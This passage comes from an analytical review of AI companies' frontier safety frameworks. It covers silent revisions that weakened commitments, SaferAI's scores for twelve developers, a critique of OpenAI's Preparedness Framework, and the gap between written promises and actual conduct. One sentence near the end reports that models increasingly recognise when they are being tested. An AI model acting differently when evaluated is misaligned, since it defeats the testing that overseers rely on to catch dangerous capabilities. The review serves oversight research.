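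| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK | General criteria for acceptable risk | No account |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | "Act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime | No |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Pause training until the security standard is in place | Delay if Anthropic clearly leads the field | Yes |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | No outside release of a high-risk model | Release once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Yes |

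In each of the first four rows, a threshold or trigger loses a figure, which Zhu describes as a recurring pattern. The rows are examples, not a full count, so they can't show that thresholds lose figures more often than they gain them. But they include most of the figures that had made the 2024 and 2025 frameworks look precise.

Anthropic's 2024 changelog did not show that the company had softened its promise to pause. Part of that promise had been removed 16 months before the public argument in 2026.

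Readers can also miss changes to a framework. Nine times, a company changed the text of a file without changing its version label. Most of the changes were trivial, such as corrected spelling, but by late March 2025 Meta had changed both the scope of its framework and the trigger for withholding a model while still labelling the document 1.1.

### How far to trust the count

The coding is the weakest part of the study. A version of Claude did the initial coding, and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of its decisions. When three new runs of the model differed from some of the results, Zhu reviewed 249 commitments again and had new instances of Claude recode them blind. No other person coded independently, and Zhu had also written the coding rules.

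This matters more for the lenient rate than for the strict one. During the rechecking, the lenient rate fell from 53 percent to 30, while the strict rate fell only from 67 percent to 64. The lenient rate depends on where the coder draws the line between a silent change and a partially announced one, and another careful coder might draw it elsewhere.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction. Agreement on whether the company had announced the change was only about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

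Anthropic also made all these coders, and its two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. There is no sign that this affected the results, but Zhu's checks could not have detected a bias shared by all Claude models. Using a few human coders would be a better test, and Zhu has released the material they would need.

The rate also depends on how changes are grouped. If a company loosens three related promises and mentions only the general subject, Zhu counts three changes. Counting by document section instead lowers the strict rate to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. Nobody has measured the same rate for other regulated documents, so it is unclear whether 64 percent is unusually high.

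### Grading twelve frameworks

Other studies have compared the frameworks at a single point in time. The simplest is METR's December 2025 list of common elements, which covers twelve policies. Six of them set conditions for halting both development and release. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions only for halting release, Magic and NVIDIA only for halting development, and Cohere for neither. The policies most often covered the threats of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

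In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The team, from the risk management group SaferAI, took its criteria from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion and published their reasons for all 780 scores.

Grading the frameworks reveals differences that counting their elements misses. METR found that nine policies covered when to test. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve companies at 10 percent or less on testing frequency, mostly because they had not committed to a regular schedule. At least four of METR's nine must therefore be among those seven.

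The overall scores were low. Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33, G42 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Amazon and Microsoft 18 each, NVIDIA and xAI 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which may partly explain why this much smaller developer came third.

| Area | Median | Highest score | Score for combining every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
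| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap between the best practices and the median is widest in governance, where companies could copy practices from banks and power stations, which have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. The gap is narrowest in risk analysis, where even the best practices are weak because nobody has yet worked out a good method. This is consistent with the difficulties developers had with their own thresholds.

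Under the criteria, a company should set a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. Ideally, this combines a probability with a degree of harm, for example less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No company had a tolerance of this kind. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI a little credit for defining severe harm in deaths and dollars, but OpenAI did not say how likely such harm would have to be before it was unacceptable. No company explained how it had chosen a tolerance. Meta scored highest in this area, at 22 percent.

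Numerical capability thresholds were also rare, and eight companies scored 10 percent or less for them. No company scored above 10 percent for setting numerical targets for its misuse safeguards. This seems to conflict with xAI's limit on how often a model may answer restricted queries, but the scorers may have counted that limit under another heading.

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost marks for weaker commitments. Google DeepMind had written that a safety case "will be updated" through further testing, and changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw its decisions with an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues accept that such changes may reflect learning, but point out that outsiders cannot tell unless the company explains them. Zhu's count suggests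 that Google DeepMind's next revision mostly strengthened its commitments.

The scores are already out of date. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, but METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, from 3.0 to 3.4.

### Requests and demands

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines a single framework in more detail, using affordance theory, which concerns what an object lets people do. A speed bump, for instance, discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses it. The paper classifies what the framework allows, encourages, requests, demands, discourages or refuses for OpenAI's leadership, Safety Advisory Group and board.

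Researchers who studied OpenAI's framework concluded that it asks for tests for a few risks but does not require any. They compared it with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk and found that OpenAI prioritized testing for only three. The chief executive can still make decisions without the advisory group, and they take this to mean that he could release a dangerous model against its advice.

The point about the chief executive is fair and important. The main conclusion is less informative than it sounds, because Coggins and colleagues base it partly on the framework being "nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no voluntary document could require anything, however well written. They also argue that OpenAI encourages the release of models with Medium capability because it deleted that level, but the deletion changed little in practice.

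Assessments of the OpenAI board's power to reverse decisions depend heavily on the method used. Stelling and colleagues, who graded the arrangement on paper, gave OpenAI 90 percent for board oversight. Coggins and colleagues classified the same provision as a mere request because they were asking whether anything would force the board to use it.

### Commitments and conduct

Comparing texts can show what a company promised, when the promise changed, who may make an exception and whether outsiders could tell, but not whether the company kept its word. For example, reading xAI's framework would not have revealed that the company released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on its testing, although it had committed to sharing such results.

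A company's safety practices can also be better than its documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21 percent and Google DeepMind at 20, while AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their narrow focus on written commitments, since other assessments also consider factors such as safety research and published reports on models. Meta's more explicit commitments are therefore weak evidence that its models were safer.

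The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) treats the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain. The frameworks typically have no explicit numerical risk thresholds, few outsiders check compliance, and companies have an uneven record of keeping earlier pledges. There is also no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases the model. Testing has become less reliable because models more often recognise that they are being tested, so a company could follow an excellent framework exactly and still miss a dangerous capability.

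Better evidence about how companies behave would have to come from incidents, disclosures and people with access to the companies, such as the METR staff who worked inside Anthropic. Comparing the frameworks' texts still helps those people, because an auditor needs to know which commitment applied at the time.

### Does scoring reward bad numbers?

Pistillo records that critics of the early frameworks wanted more specific thresholds that were easier to verify, and the later studies mostly share that preference. But a company judged this way can earn marks for a precise figure that makes no sense.

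Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 90 percent for testing frequency, even though the sixfold rise in performance it uses cannot be measured. They gave Anthropic 100 percent for a schedule that included the unexplained fourfold interval. Zhu counted xAI's removal of its limit on MASK as a weakening.

The objection counts against the 75 percent figure, at least if readers take "weaker" to mean "more dangerous". It matters much less for Zhu's silent revision rate, because a company should tell people it has removed a bad figure even if removing it was an improvement. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the problem too, writing that they assess whether a commitment is present and not whether it is any good. One of their criteria is whether a company has justified its thresholds. No company scored above 50 percent on it, but a company can make up for a low score there with precise wording elsewhere.

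Even a badly chosen number makes a company somewhat easier to hold to account. Stein-Perlman could show that xAI's limit on MASK was useless because xAI had named the test and the score. Nobody could show that a promise of "appropriate safeguards" was useless in the same way, because the company could always reply that it meant something better. A study of whether outsiders can hold companies to their word can therefore reasonably reward precision, as long as nobody reads the result as a ranking of safety.

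Graders could reduce the problem by giving each threshold two marks, one for how clear it is and one for the evidence behind it. Naver's rule would score well on clarity and badly on evidence. Pistillo proposed having standards bodies choose the measures instead of the companies. They would break each dangerous ability down into simpler skills that a model must have first, and every developer would test for the same ones. This would stop a company from picking a flattering test, but the standards bodies would still have to decide how much of each skill is too much, and a mistake in a shared standard would affect every company that used it.
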